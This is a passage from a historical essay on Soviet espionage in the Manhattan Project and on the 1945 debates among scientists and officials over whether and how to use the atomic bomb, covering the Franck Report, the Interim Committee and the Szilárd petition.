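Ord writes that Hall gave the Soviets a detailed description of the implosion bomb that month, but the journalist's account of his talk with Hall, which Vassiliev copied, describes "a kind of cannon within a bomb", which sounds like the gun design. Hall also said that his division did not work on the bomb's structure. His written report may have contained more, but it is safer to date his disclosures about implosion to 1945. In May of that year Sax came back from New Mexico with Hall's notes, which Sax had copied in milk onto a newspaper, and in June the New York officers sent Moscow technical data from Hall on the bomb's structure.

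David Greenglass was an Army machinist who arrived at Los Alamos in August 1944 and worked on the explosive parts of the implosion bomb. His brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, who ran a group of sources for the KGB, recruited Greenglass's wife, Ruth, that November and sent her to New Mexico to ask for his help. The Army's secrecy rule had kept Greenglass from knowing what his work was for, and he later testified that he learned he was working on an atomic bomb only when Ruth told him.

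Greenglass gave papers to Gold in June 1945 and more to Rosenberg in September. The papers included a 22-page description of the bomb and 33 pages of other material that the KGB rated highly valuable. After his arrest, Greenglass said that the United States had been wrong to keep atomic information from an ally. He also liked the money, and Gold reported leaving Greenglass and his wife a considerable sum, "which they were both happy to receive".

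In *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, Klehr and Haynes (2019) identified the fourth known spy at Los Alamos as Oscar Seborer, an Army technician with some engineering training who worked at Oak Ridge and then, from 1944 to 1946, at Los Alamos. In 1955 a communist lawyer, Isidore Needleman, told a friend who was an FBI informant that Seborer had given the Soviets "the formula for the 'A' bomb". Klehr and Haynes convincingly matched the informant's reports with a 1947 KGB message about three brothers, one of whom had been at Los Alamos.

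It is much less clear what Seborer passed. According to the KGB message, his group had hardly been used. But he may have worked for the GRU earlier, and the Soviet Union decorated him in 1964. His motive was probably political, since his whole family was drawn to communism. He left the United States in 1951, four years before the FBI learned what he had done, and died in Moscow in 2015.

George Koval, an American citizen, was living in the Soviet Union when the GRU recruited him. This happened by 1939, before the Manhattan Project existed, so nothing he saw on the project could have persuaded him to spy. In 1944 he became a radiation officer at Oak Ridge. Ord thinks that Koval, probably in 1945, passed on details of the initiator, the device at the centre of the implosion bomb that starts the chain reaction.

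### Perseus and the reports of 1943

Ord's list also includes "Perseus", an unknown physicist who supposedly gave the Soviets 237 summaries of American research papers in the spring of 1943, but Klehr and Haynes conclude that "There was no Perseus." Ord took the claim from Rhodes's 1995 book. KGB veterans had described such a spy in memoirs a few years earlier, but the Venona cables, which the American government released, also in 1995, pointed to a different explanation. Russian intelligence had invented Perseus to protect Hall, who was still alive and had not been publicly exposed.

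The summaries may well have been genuine, in which case somebody else sent them. It is also unclear who supplied the most valuable Soviet discovery of that spring, the news that a reactor could run on ordinary uranium and make plutonium for a bomb. Ord credits this to Fuchs, with a question mark. But Ord dates the discovery to March, and the GRU's own list of what it received from Fuchs shows nothing between two deliveries in September 1941 and the next on 26 May 1943. Broda is a better candidate because he worked on reactors and read the American reports, and his first account had left London in January. This is an inference from dates and access, and another source may yet turn up.

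### Why plutonium and implosion mattered most

Soviet physicists had considered reactors before the war, but they wrongly assumed that the uranium and the moderator had to be mixed evenly. In 1940 they calculated that such a mixture would work only with enriched uranium. That seemed to rule reactors out, because enrichment was the most expensive step.

Soviet physicists learned from the reports of 1943 that the British and Americans were building reactors with natural uranium. Knowing that others had a solution was enough to send them back to the problem, and they almost immediately found the answer Szilárd had reached in July 1939. The uranium should be in separate lumps, spaced out in a lattice through the moderator. Neutrons that leave one lump then slow down before they reach the next, and fewer are lost to uranium-238 on the way.

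The news about plutonium gave the Soviets a reason to build the reactor, because plutonium let them make a bomb without isotope separation. In the American project, the uranium-235 bomb cost about three times as much as the plutonium bomb, and fewer were produced. For a poorer country at war, the news was probably the most useful thing a spy could have reported.

But a plutonium bomb needed implosion, because plutonium-240, the impurity that rules out a gun-type design, is practically impossible to remove. Los Alamos discovered this problem only after committing to plutonium, and was lucky that someone had already suggested implosion. Ord thinks the Americans might have given up on plutonium if they had understood the difficulty earlier.

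In March 1945 Soviet scientists learned that implosion could be useful, and by October they had the details. The hardest parts were the initiator and the explosive lenses, which are shaped charges that focus the blast inwards. Fuchs knew the theory, and Greenglass had machined parts for the lenses. Having several sources was valuable because Moscow had to consider that any report might be mistaken or planted. In July 1945 Soviet officers in New York noted that Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass had given mostly overlapping information about the first bomb.

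### How much time the Soviet Union saved

In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet programme, noted that the latest documents he had reviewed came to about 3,000 pages. A postwar Soviet estimate put the total at 10,000 typewritten pages. These page counts are a poor measure of how much the scientists learned. In a plan from the autumn of 1945, KGB officers complained that up to 3,000 pages of their material at Kurchatov's laboratory had "barely been used to this day" and asked for help in organising and translating it. The officers had an obvious interest in blaming the scientists for slow progress, and Kurchatov had clearly read a good deal, but much of the material had probably still not been studied.

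The usual estimate is that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Rhodes favours two, mainly because Soviet physicists learned about plutonium in March 1943 and would otherwise have had to wait until August 1945, when the Smyth Report described it.

There is a good argument that uranium supply, rather than espionage, determined how fast the Soviet programme moved. In 1943 the Soviet Union had a couple of tonnes of uranium, and a graphite reactor needs about 50. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore. Soviet troops then found a stock of uranium in Germany, which Kurchatov said brought his first reactor forward by about a year. The programme was also tiny, with about 20 scientists in 1943, and expanded greatly only after Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked.

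Stolen information saves time only if the work would otherwise have had to wait for it. For most of the 29 months between March 1943 and August 1945, Kurchatov had neither the uranium nor the staff to build a plutonium reactor, so not all of the head start Rhodes describes was time saved. It still helped the Soviets, who began building heavy water plants in 1943, once they understood what heavy water was for, and knew how much uranium they had to find.

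The case that spying helped is stronger for implosion, because the Smyth Report left it out. Without spies, Soviet scientists would have had to discover the problem with plutonium and then solve it, perhaps after they had produced the plutonium. The spies' information let them build a near copy of the Nagasaki bomb. The claim that spying saved about a year is easier to defend than the claim that it saved two, though any such figure is a guess about how the Soviet programme would have gone without it.

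### How long the American monopoly lasted

The Soviet Union's first bomb test, in August 1949, came 49 months after the first American test (*Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project*, The Moscow Times, 2019). In 1945 Groves thought the Soviets might need as long as twenty years. Seven Met Lab scientists estimated in the Franck Report of June 1945 that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start.

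The scientists were right about how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb, and Groves was badly wrong. Spying makes their forecast look slightly better than it was, because they had not allowed for it. But if spying saved one or two years, the Soviet Union would still have had a bomb by 1950 or 1951 without it, far closer to the scientists' estimate than to Groves's. Groves had relied heavily on controlling the supply of uranium. That worked for a few years with high-grade ore, but low-grade ore is too common for any country to control.

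British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos went home with much of the same knowledge that Fuchs was passing to Moscow, yet Britain did not test a bomb until 1952. The knowledge helped the Soviet Union much more because its government was quicker to pay for the reactors and factories.

### A few people with the right access

Four known spies among the thousands of people employed at Los Alamos during the war were enough to give away the design of the implosion bomb, and one of them may have contributed little. The papers and parts they handled mattered more than their rank. Hall was barely out of college and Greenglass was a machinist. In London, a secretary at a metals research association, code-named Tina, had supplied more than 35 secret reports by June 1945.

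Most of these people acted from conviction. Their countries were allied with the Soviet Union, and the United States was openly sending it huge quantities of goods and industrial information. American officials even approved a Soviet request for a kilogram of uranium, though they made sure it was impure. Ord notes that Soviet officers who approached physicists found appeals to the good of the world more effective than money.

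The KGB was mostly disappointed when it offered sources money. One source, code-named Quantum, would not say what he knew until he was sure of his terms, and Moscow decided that he was unreliable because only money swayed him. Another, an engineer code-named Persian, was offered a job at a project site where the KGB badly wanted an agent. Moscow was ready to make up any loss of income, but he stayed in New York, where he had a comfortable apartment, a sick wife and a share in a summer hotel.

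American security officers were focused on scientists other than Fuchs. The FBI was tapping Oppenheimer's telephone by 1941, and the Army had agents follow Szilárd. KGB officers believed that Oppenheimer was a secret communist and discussed recruiting him for years, but Vassiliev's extracts contain no record that they succeeded. Fuchs, who really was a communist, arrived with the British mission, and the Americans relied on the British to have vetted him. The most complete record of his politics was probably in Germany. In February 1945 he asked Gold to have the Gestapo's files on him in Kiel and Berlin destroyed before anyone else could get them.

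Security did make spying harder. KGB officers tried and failed for more than three years to recruit Clarence Hiskey, a chemist who had blurted out the project's existence to a communist acquaintance in 1942 and then begged him to keep quiet. Fear of surveillance also kept couriers away from Los Alamos for months at a time, and Moscow learned the details of the Hiroshima explosion from an American press conference. But the reports that these measures delayed were still useful when they arrived. Even perfect loyalty would not have hidden the project completely, because Soviet scientists had already realized there was something to look for when physicists' names disappeared from the journals.

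Political opinions were also a poor guide to who would spy. In early 1945 Hall's roommate at Los Alamos complained that the British and American governments were hiding the bomb from the Soviet Union, and said he would tell the Soviets himself if he could. An officer listening for disloyal talk would have noticed him before Hall. But when Hall hinted that he had already done something of the kind, the roommate became frightened, took back everything he had said and moved out within two weeks.

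## The Franck Report and the advice given in June 1945

By the winter of 1944, the physicists who had joined the project because they feared a German bomb no longer had reason to fear one, though few of them knew it. Allied troops took Strasbourg in late November, and an American intelligence mission code-named Alsos searched the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading German theorist. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and had not even built a working reactor.

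Groves and a small circle of officials learned of this but made no general announcement to the laboratories. In *The Franck Report* (June 1945), Franck, Hughes and colleagues wrote that they had lived in "constant apprehension" about German work "to the last day of the European war". Nina Byers, in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (2002), thinks the fear was already fading in 1943, when the war turned against Germany. The fear probably lasted longer for some scientists than for others. Franck's group also had a reason to stress the German threat, because they had to explain why scientists who had begun work on the weapon now objected to its use.

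The Army's plans for the bomb did not depend on the war with Germany. In May 1943 the Military Policy Committee discussed where to use the first bomb and favoured a concentration of Japanese ships. If the bomb failed, it would sink in deep water, and the members thought the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn from it. In March 1945 Groves and the under secretary of war agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but "would not remove the necessity for going ahead". In a briefing prepared a month later for Harry Truman, the new President, Groves wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan", according to William Burr's document collection, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005).

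### Rotblat's departure and the scientists who stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British mission at Los Alamos, left the project in December 1944. He is usually described as the only scientist who resigned on moral grounds. He wrote in 1985 that he had joined only to deter Hitler from using a bomb, and saw no purpose in staying once Germany had given up on building one. He also recalled hearing Groves say that the real target was the Soviet Union.

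Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports a more complicated account of Rotblat's departure from his biographer, Andrew Brown. Rotblat had refused to take British or American nationality. Groves did not want scientists carrying the bomb's secrets around the world after the war, so he interviewed Rotblat personally before letting him join. In December 1944, French scientists on the Canadian branch of the project wanted to visit Joliot-Curie, by then a known communist, in newly liberated Paris. A diplomatic row followed, and James Chadwick, the head of the British mission, had good reason to simplify matters by removing everyone who was not British.

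Brown therefore argues that Rotblat's superiors pushed him out, which would make the project's one famous resignation partly a dismissal. Rotblat's wife and family were also trapped in Poland, and he warned readers in 1985 that he had left "extraneous personal elements" out of his account. Still, nobody doubts his convictions, since he spent most of his life working for disarmament.

Rotblat's article also lists the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and these scientists thought any debate about using it could wait until after the test. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan. Some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral doubts and were content to let others decide. Feynman said in a late BBC interview that, while racing to finish the work, he forgot to think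 about why he had joined.

Robert Wilson, a young physicist who led one of the experimental divisions at Los Alamos, did raise the question. Around the beginning of 1945 he called a meeting on "The Impact of the Gadget on Civilization" ("the gadget" was the laboratory's name for the bomb). Oppenheimer tried to talk him out of it, then came and spoke. Wilson recalled decades later that Oppenheimer persuaded the few dozen people there that the worst outcome would be for the war to end with the bomb still secret. The founding conference of the United Nations was due in April, and Oppenheimer argued that the delegates would be planning for peace without knowing what the next war might be like. Wilson went back to work but later regretted not stopping when Germany surrendered.

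Oppenheimer had given his colleagues a reason to finish the bomb and reveal it, but not to drop it on a city, since a test in front of foreign witnesses would have ended the secrecy just as well.

### Early proposals for international control

Niels Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and advised Los Alamos, wanted the Americans and British to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready. He hoped that early openness would prevent an arms race and help establish international control, meaning an international body in charge of dangerous atomic materials and plants. His friend Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, took the idea to Roosevelt, who seemed sympathetic and suggested asking Winston Churchill's opinion. Bohr went to London in 1944, and Churchill angrily rejected the proposal. Roosevelt saw Bohr that August and again seemed encouraging.

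In September, however, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York, and signed a note rejecting Bohr's idea. They also ordered inquiries into his activities to make sure he was not leaking information to the Russians. They were more tentative about using the bomb, writing that it "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". When Einstein learned of Bohr's failure, he suggested that the two of them write privately to leading scientists in the key countries. According to Byers, Bohr declined because he thought they should respect wartime security.

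Bohr had more allies among senior officials than he may have realised. On 30 September 1944 Bush and Conant warned Stimson in a memorandum that secrecy had limits and that countries might race to build atomic weapons. To prevent this, they wanted governments to exchange information and accept inspection. Historians quoted by Burr think the two men were trying to correct Roosevelt's belief that America and Britain could keep a monopoly after the war.

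The Met Lab reached a similar conclusion in November. Compton had asked Zay Jeffries, a metallurgist from General Electric, to chair a committee on the future of atomic energy, and its members included Fermi and Franck. Most of their report, *Prospectus on Nucleonics*, which historians call the Jeffries Report, concerned research and industry. But it also warned that no country could rely on staying ahead and recommended an international administration with police powers. The report had no visible effect on policy.

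### The Interim Committee's decision

In early May 1945, with Truman's approval, Stimson formed the Interim Committee to advise on the use of the bomb and on policy after the war. Its other members were Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton (Arthur's brother), Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, Assistant Secretary of State William Clayton and James Byrnes, who soon became Secretary of State. George Harrison, Stimson's assistant, chaired it when Stimson was absent. The committee met eight times from 9 May, according to the Nuclear Museum. It also set up a Scientific Panel of four physicists, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, to advise it, although Bush had told the physicists four years earlier not to discuss policy.

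The panel joined the committee's meeting on 31 May. Compton later wrote that everyone seemed to treat the use of the bomb as a foregone conclusion. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, Lawrence suggested over lunch that demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese might persuade them to surrender. The others objected that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area or shoot down the plane, and that the weapon would lose its power to shock.

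The committee then agreed that the best target would be an essential war plant with a large workforce living close around it. The historian Barton Bernstein, cited by Burr, calls this an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, because the workers' homes would contain women and children. Marshall, the Army chief of staff, had warned two days earlier of the "opprobrium" that might follow an ill-considered use of such force. At the meeting he asked whether to invite two Russian scientists to watch the first test. Byrnes objected that Stalin would then want to join the partnership. The members also discussed the problem of "undesirable scientists".

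On 1 June the committee heard from executives of DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide, companies that had built and run the plants. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*, the executives confirmed the members' view that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in production. At Byrnes's suggestion, the committee then advised using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. On 6 June Stimson told Truman that the committee also recommended giving no warning. He admitted at the same meeting that he was uneasy about the bombing of Japanese cities, partly because it might damage America's reputation and partly because it might leave no suitable target for the atomic bomb.

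The committee had chosen military use and dismissed a demonstration ten days before Franck's group finished writing. It is unclear how much the group knew of this. Compton briefed the Met Lab's staff on 2 June, and the Department of Energy says he reported the committee's conclusions. Byers thinks he mentioned only that the committee existed. The Franck Report fits her version better, because its preamble describes the committee as a hopeful sign and treats the question of use as open.

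### Why the report came from Chicago

By 1943 the main work on the bomb had moved from Chicago to Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos. In The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, the political scientist John Mark Hansen points out that this gave the scientists still at Chicago's Met Lab time to think about what would follow. The younger ones held seminars on the subject despite Army orders to meet only in twos and threes. One of them, John Simpson, later recalled that because of security, he had not known that his seniors were having the same discussions.

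James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate in physics, had served in the First World War as an officer in the German unit that introduced chlorine gas to the battlefield. His friend Bohr criticised him harshly for it, and Franck came to regret it deeply.

Franck's committee had six other members: the physicists Leo Szilárd, Donald Hughes and J. C. Stearns, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, and J. J. Nickson from the laboratory's medical side. Rabinowitch wrote the draft and credited Franck and Szilárd with its emphasis on Japan. The Target Committee's *Summary of Target Committee Meetings* (1945) lists a Dr Stearns among those who met in Oppenheimer's office on 10 May. He was probably J. C. Stearns, which would mean that a member of Franck's committee had already met with the group choosing the target cities.

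### The Franck Report's argument

Franck and colleagues wrote as "a small group of citizens" who knew of a danger unknown to the rest of mankind and felt a duty to report it. They did not claim authority on national policy. They argued that scientists had usually been able to provide a defence against the weapons they created, but could promise none against the atomic bomb, so protection had to come from political agreement.

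The Franck Report first considered whether the United States could stay safe without an international agreement. It concluded that secrecy would not be enough, because British scientists already knew most of what the Americans knew, the French could catch up quickly, and the Russians had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the work within a few years. After the war, the project's own scientists would scatter to universities and keep working on related problems. The United States also could not rely on cornering the world's uranium, because a country as large as the Soviet Union was likely to find some of its own.

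The Franck Report also argued that building more bombs than anyone else would not protect the United States, because an attacker could plant bombs in American cities in advance and set them off together. A rival who expected to lose a long race would be tempted to strike early. The United States was especially exposed because so much of its industry and population was in a few large cities. The report estimated that an attacker with ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy at least 500 square miles. The only other defence it could suggest was to spread out cities and factories until no 500 square miles were worth attacking, and it admitted that the difficulties were "staggering".

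The Franck Report argued that an international agreement to abolish the bomb was possible because every other country had as much to fear from it as the United States did. Only a lack of trust stood in the way, so it was very important how the United States first revealed the bomb. Dropping one on Japan without warning would deeply shock Russia, neutral countries and even allies. They would then be hard to convince that a government that had secretly built and suddenly used such a weapon wanted to abolish it. The report compared the bomb to poison gas, which the United States had stockpiled but not used, and which most Americans did not want used even to shorten the war.

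The Franck Report therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations (then the name for the wartime alliance). Afterwards, if the allies and the American public approved, the United States could give Japan an ultimatum to surrender or evacuate a particular region, and then use the bomb against it.

The Franck Report ended its argument by addressing readers who thought international control was hopeless. If they were right, it argued, an arms race was coming, and the United States should delay its start for as long as possible. Within five or six years, new production methods could give the United States a substantial stockpile, while other countries would have to work without knowing that "the thing does work". In that case, even a demonstration would be a mistake, unless Congress and the public refused to keep funding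 the work without one.

This part has held up well, since Hiroshima did give other countries that certainty. Its weakness is that the Soviet Union already had the documents. Even without spies, the delay would have been short, because Franck's group itself argued that secrecy would hold for only a few years. The delay might also have reduced trust somewhat, and the group acknowledged that other governments could resent a weapon developed in secret.

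The Franck Report was less reliable on the bomb itself. It predicted a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT "ten years hence", but the Nagasaki bomb released about that much energy two months after the report. Compartmentalization probably explains the mistake. It weakened the report's case, which included doubt that the first bombs, being small and inefficient, would break Japan's resistance.

The Franck Report proposed two schemes for international control. Under the first, inspectors would ration uranium ore so strictly that no country could make explosives on a large scale, though this would also rule out nuclear power. The second required more trust and would let countries produce as much uranium as they liked while inspectors accounted for every pound. Both schemes required real inspection because, the report argued, no country could stake its existence on other countries' signatures.

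### How the report reached Stimson's office

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. One of Stimson's aides falsely told him that the secretary was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) also quotes Compton's attached note. Compton complained that the report ignored the lives that using the bomb would probably save, and that unless the bomb was used, the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would be like.

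Compton's first complaint, that the report left out the saving of American lives, was wrong. Franck's group had mentioned it and argued that the loss of trust might outweigh it. His second complaint was about the need for a warning, which the group believed a demonstration would give. Byers reads Compton's note as an attempt to blunt the report, since Compton also assured Stimson that the Scientific Panel would deal with it in a few days. Burr points out that Compton urged Stimson to study the report. Compton could have done both, because a director forwarding a report he disagreed with had good reason to add his own view.

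Nobody knows whether Stimson read the Franck Report. Harrison sent him a summary of its main arguments on 26 June, but by then the Interim Committee had confirmed its decision. Rabinowitch later remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

The Army paid the report closer attention in 1946, when Rabinowitch asked permission to publish it. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, compared the versions and found that the censors had removed several purely political passages and changed a phrase about leaving the decision to "military tacticians alone". They also typed over one sentence and inked it out. Wellerstein deciphered it from the original, with one word uncertain. It expressed a fear that unannounced use "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany".

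### The Scientific Panel's answer

The panel gave its answer on 16 June, in a statement of barely a page that Oppenheimer signed for all four members. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, said their colleagues were "not unanimous". Some wanted a purely technical demonstration and feared that using the bomb would prejudice later negotiations. Others wanted to use it at once to save American lives, and thought this would also improve the chances of preventing future wars. The panel sided with the second group and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

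The four also wrote that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems the bomb raised, though they had just given an opinion on those problems. Whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender depended on the state of the Japanese government and army, about which they knew very little. Oppenheimer conceded in testimony in 1954 that they "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan" and had assumed that an invasion was inevitable because officials had told them so.

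The panel judged the demonstration by whether it would end the war. Franck's group cared more about whether other countries would afterwards trust the United States enough to accept inspection, and a demonstration might have helped with that even if Japan had fought on. The panel also thought that military use could improve international relations, but it gave almost no argument for this.

Closeness to the government fits the split at least as well as workload does. All four panel members had led large parts of the project, Oppenheimer was advising on targets, and the three scientific administrators on the Interim Committee (Bush, Conant and Karl Compton) joined in its recommendation. Los Alamos was rushing to finish the bombs while Chicago had time for second thoughts, but that difference doesn't account for Arthur Compton, who ran the Met Lab and still endorsed use, or for Wilson, who found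 an audience for his doubts at Los Alamos.

The scientists chosen to advise officials had more information about the government's plans and more responsibility for the result. They had also spent years working with the Army, and officials had picked them partly for that reason, so access may not have changed their minds. Arthur Compton's beliefs suited the role. In 1946 he proposed keeping the peace with a world police force armed with atomic bombs. The seven signatures on the Franck Report are also too few to establish what most of the Met Lab thought, which a poll in July addressed.

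### Could a demonstration have worked?

Several of the objections raised at lunch on 31 May applied only if the Americans held the demonstration over Japan and announced it beforehand. The Japanese could not have moved prisoners to a barren island under American control, or shot down a plane there. The risk of a dud was more serious, but it shrank on 16 July, when the plutonium bomb worked in the New Mexico desert. Engineers were confident enough in the uranium bomb to use it without a full test.

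The scarcity of bombs was a better objection. Stimson (1947), in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, wrote that the United States had no bombs to waste, and in early August it had only two ready, with a third expected later that month. Using one on an island would have delayed the bombing of a second city until the third was ready. Byers answers that there was time, because the invasion of Japan was not due until 1 November. That is true, but soldiers, civilians and prisoners were dying across Asia every week, and officials would have had to justify the delay to the families of those who died.

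The strongest evidence for the panel's view came afterwards. Even after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet declaration of war and the news of Nagasaki, Japan's war leaders were evenly split over surrender terms, and the Emperor had to decide. An explosion on an empty island would probably not have persuaded them to surrender on its own. Szilárd himself said in 1960 that he did not think a demonstration had been "the real issue". He thought the United States should have been willing to negotiate.

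### Bard's dissent and the advice to tell Stalin

The Interim Committee confirmed its recommendation on 21 June. Six days later Ralph Bard, one of its own members, dissented. In *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb*, Bard (1945) wanted to give Japan two or three days' warning, in keeping with America's position as a "great humanitarian nation". He also suspected that the Japanese government was looking for a way to surrender. He suggested that after the coming Allied conference at Potsdam, American envoys could meet Japanese representatives somewhere on the China coast, tell them about the bomb and Russia's position, and pass on any assurances the President cared to give about the Emperor.

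Bard's proposal avoided most of the problems of a demonstration. It didn't use up a bomb and, if the warning named no city, it gave the Japanese no particular place to defend. Bard wrote that nobody's estimate of its chances was worth much and that "the only way to find out is to try it out." Historians disagree about whether he took the proposal to Truman. According to Burr, Gar Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard raised the matter with Truman, who replied that he had already considered a warning. Bernstein notes that Bard later denied any such meeting and that the White House appointment logs support his denial.

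The two sides among the scientists largely agreed that the United States should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. The panel recommended telling Russia, France and China, and asking them for suggestions on how to cooperate. Harrison told Stimson that many of the scientists wanted the government to inform Stalin, whether or not they supported the Franck Report. On 21 June the Interim Committee accepted a reduced version, in which Truman would mention at Potsdam that the United States was preparing to use a new weapon. On 24 July Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not say that it was atomic or ask for suggestions. Stalin, whose spies had been reporting on the project for years, showed little interest.

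## The Szilárd petition and why it did not change the decision

In March 1945 Szilárd wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt, arguing that the bomb would matter far more in the years after the war than during it. He also warned that bombs could be planted in American cities, a warning that later appeared in the Franck Report. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to see Szilárd. According to Byers, the letter was unopened on Roosevelt's desk when he died on 12 April.

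Szilárd then found an acquaintance with connections in Kansas City, Truman's political home, and got an appointment at the White House. Truman sent him on to James Byrnes, the future Secretary of State, instead of seeing him. In late May Szilárd travelled to Byrnes's home in South Carolina with Harold Urey and Walter Bartky, an assistant director of the Met Lab.

At the meeting, Szilárd argued against using the bomb on Japan, warned of an arms race with the Soviet Union and proposed that a group of scientists advise the Cabinet directly. He later recalled that Byrnes thought the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable" in Eastern Europe and said Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Afterwards Szilárd told his companions that the world would be better off if he had become the American Secretary of State and Byrnes had become a physicist in Hungary. In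 his own account, which Zachary Lerangis quotes in Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class*, Byrnes complained of Szilárd's "general demeanor and his desire to participate in policymaking". Both accounts are unflattering to the other man, but they are broadly consistent. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) adds that Byrnes refused to pass the memorandum to Truman.

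Szilárd, who later signed the Franck Report, had made much of its argument to Byrnes in person a few days before Byrnes proposed the Interim Committee's recommendation.

### From the first draft to the last

That summer the Army suddenly prohibited telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos, and Szilárd guessed that the test was close. He later said he no longer thought anyone could dissuade the government from bombing Japanese cities, but believed the scientists should go on record against it on moral grounds. Szilárd (1945) told colleagues much the same in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*. He wrote that many of them blamed individual Germans for failing to protest against their government's acts, even though those Germans would have risked life and liberty, while the scientists risked only the displeasure of the people in charge of the project.

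The first draft of the petition, dated 3 July, is blunter than the version historians usually quote. In *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), Szilárd called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities". He compared American air raids on Japan with the German raids on England that Americans had condemned a few years earlier, and in the last paragraph he asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed this draft (Szilárd later remembered about 53), but once he began rewriting it to win more support, he no longer intended to send Truman this version.

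The final version is dated 17 July, the day after the test in New Mexico. Szilárd cut the comparison with Germany and the line about annihilation, and "the destruction of Japanese cities" became "attacks by atomic bombs". In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), Szilárd and his co-signers asked Truman for two things:

1. He should rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs in the war unless it had published in detail the terms it would impose on Japan, and Japan, knowing those terms, had refused to surrender.
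2. If Japan did refuse, he should decide whether to use the bombs in the light of the petition's arguments and his other moral responsibilities.

The signers' main argument was that the country that set the precedent of using the bomb might bear the responsibility for "opening the door to an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". They also argued that the United States' lead in atomic power obliged it to show restraint, and that without restraint it would find it harder to bring the new weapons under control after the war.

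Szilárd's petition asked Truman only to publish the surrender terms. It did not ask him to rule out using the bomb, to demonstrate it first, or to promise that Japan could keep its Emperor. Ord writes that the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July, in which the Allies called on Japan to surrender, lacked the warning of a novel weapon that Szilárd had wanted, but the petition did not ask for one. It is debatable whether the Declaration met even the request for terms. It published terms, which Japan did not accept, but it also renewed the demand for unconditional surrender and left out the Emperor's future, the point that worried Japan's leaders most.

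Historians also disagree about how much Szilárd changed between the drafts. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, argues that the two are strikingly similar, because the first also says that the United States might have to re-examine its position if Japan refused published terms. Arthur Compton, however, described the first draft as an outright rejection of the bomb. Kirstein is right about the body of the first draft, but its final request omits the condition, so a President who granted it as written would have forbidden using the bomb for the time being. Eighteen scientists at Oak Ridge noticed this at the time and endorsed everything in the draft except its last paragraph.

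Seventy people, including Szilárd, signed the final version. They included Wigner, Bartky and John Simpson, and at least a dozen people who worked in biology or health. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilárd and J. J. Nickson signed. Later accounts give different totals, partly because the signatures were on nine separate copies. Szilárd repeatedly gave the total as 67. Mitchell, in *The First Nuclear Protest*, gives more than 150, which is about the combined total for Chicago and Oak Ridge.

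### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

Wigner brought the first draft of the petition to Oak Ridge, where it circulated among scientists at the Clinton Laboratories. Eighteen of them objected to its last paragraph and wrote their own petition on 13 July. They wanted the United States to share responsibility for using the bomb with its allies, and to use it only after "convincing warnings" that a new weapon would follow if Japan refused to surrender. This went further than anything Szilárd had asked for. Kirstein counts 87 names on the Oak Ridge petitions, more than Szilárd collected in Chicago.

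The Army then stopped the petition from circulating there. According to the Nuclear Museum, officers called it a security risk because it implied that the project had a usable weapon. Their concern was reasonable, since nobody could petition against using the bomb without revealing that there would soon be one. Secrecy also meant that the scientists could not lawfully discuss whether to use the bomb with most of their coworkers.

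Some at Oak Ridge wanted the bomb used at once. George Parker, a chemist, wrote to Compton on 16 July that an impressive victory would help American diplomacy to "tame the present hard-booted Russian ego". He and a colleague, D. S. Ballantine, also wrote a counterpetition accusing Szilárd of endangering the project's security. They claimed to speak for people with sons and daughters at the front, and predicted that later generations would see the bomb as an everyday weapon. Ballantine may have had second thoughts, since in September he signed a petition criticising Groves for telling the public that an American monopoly would guarantee victory in a future war.

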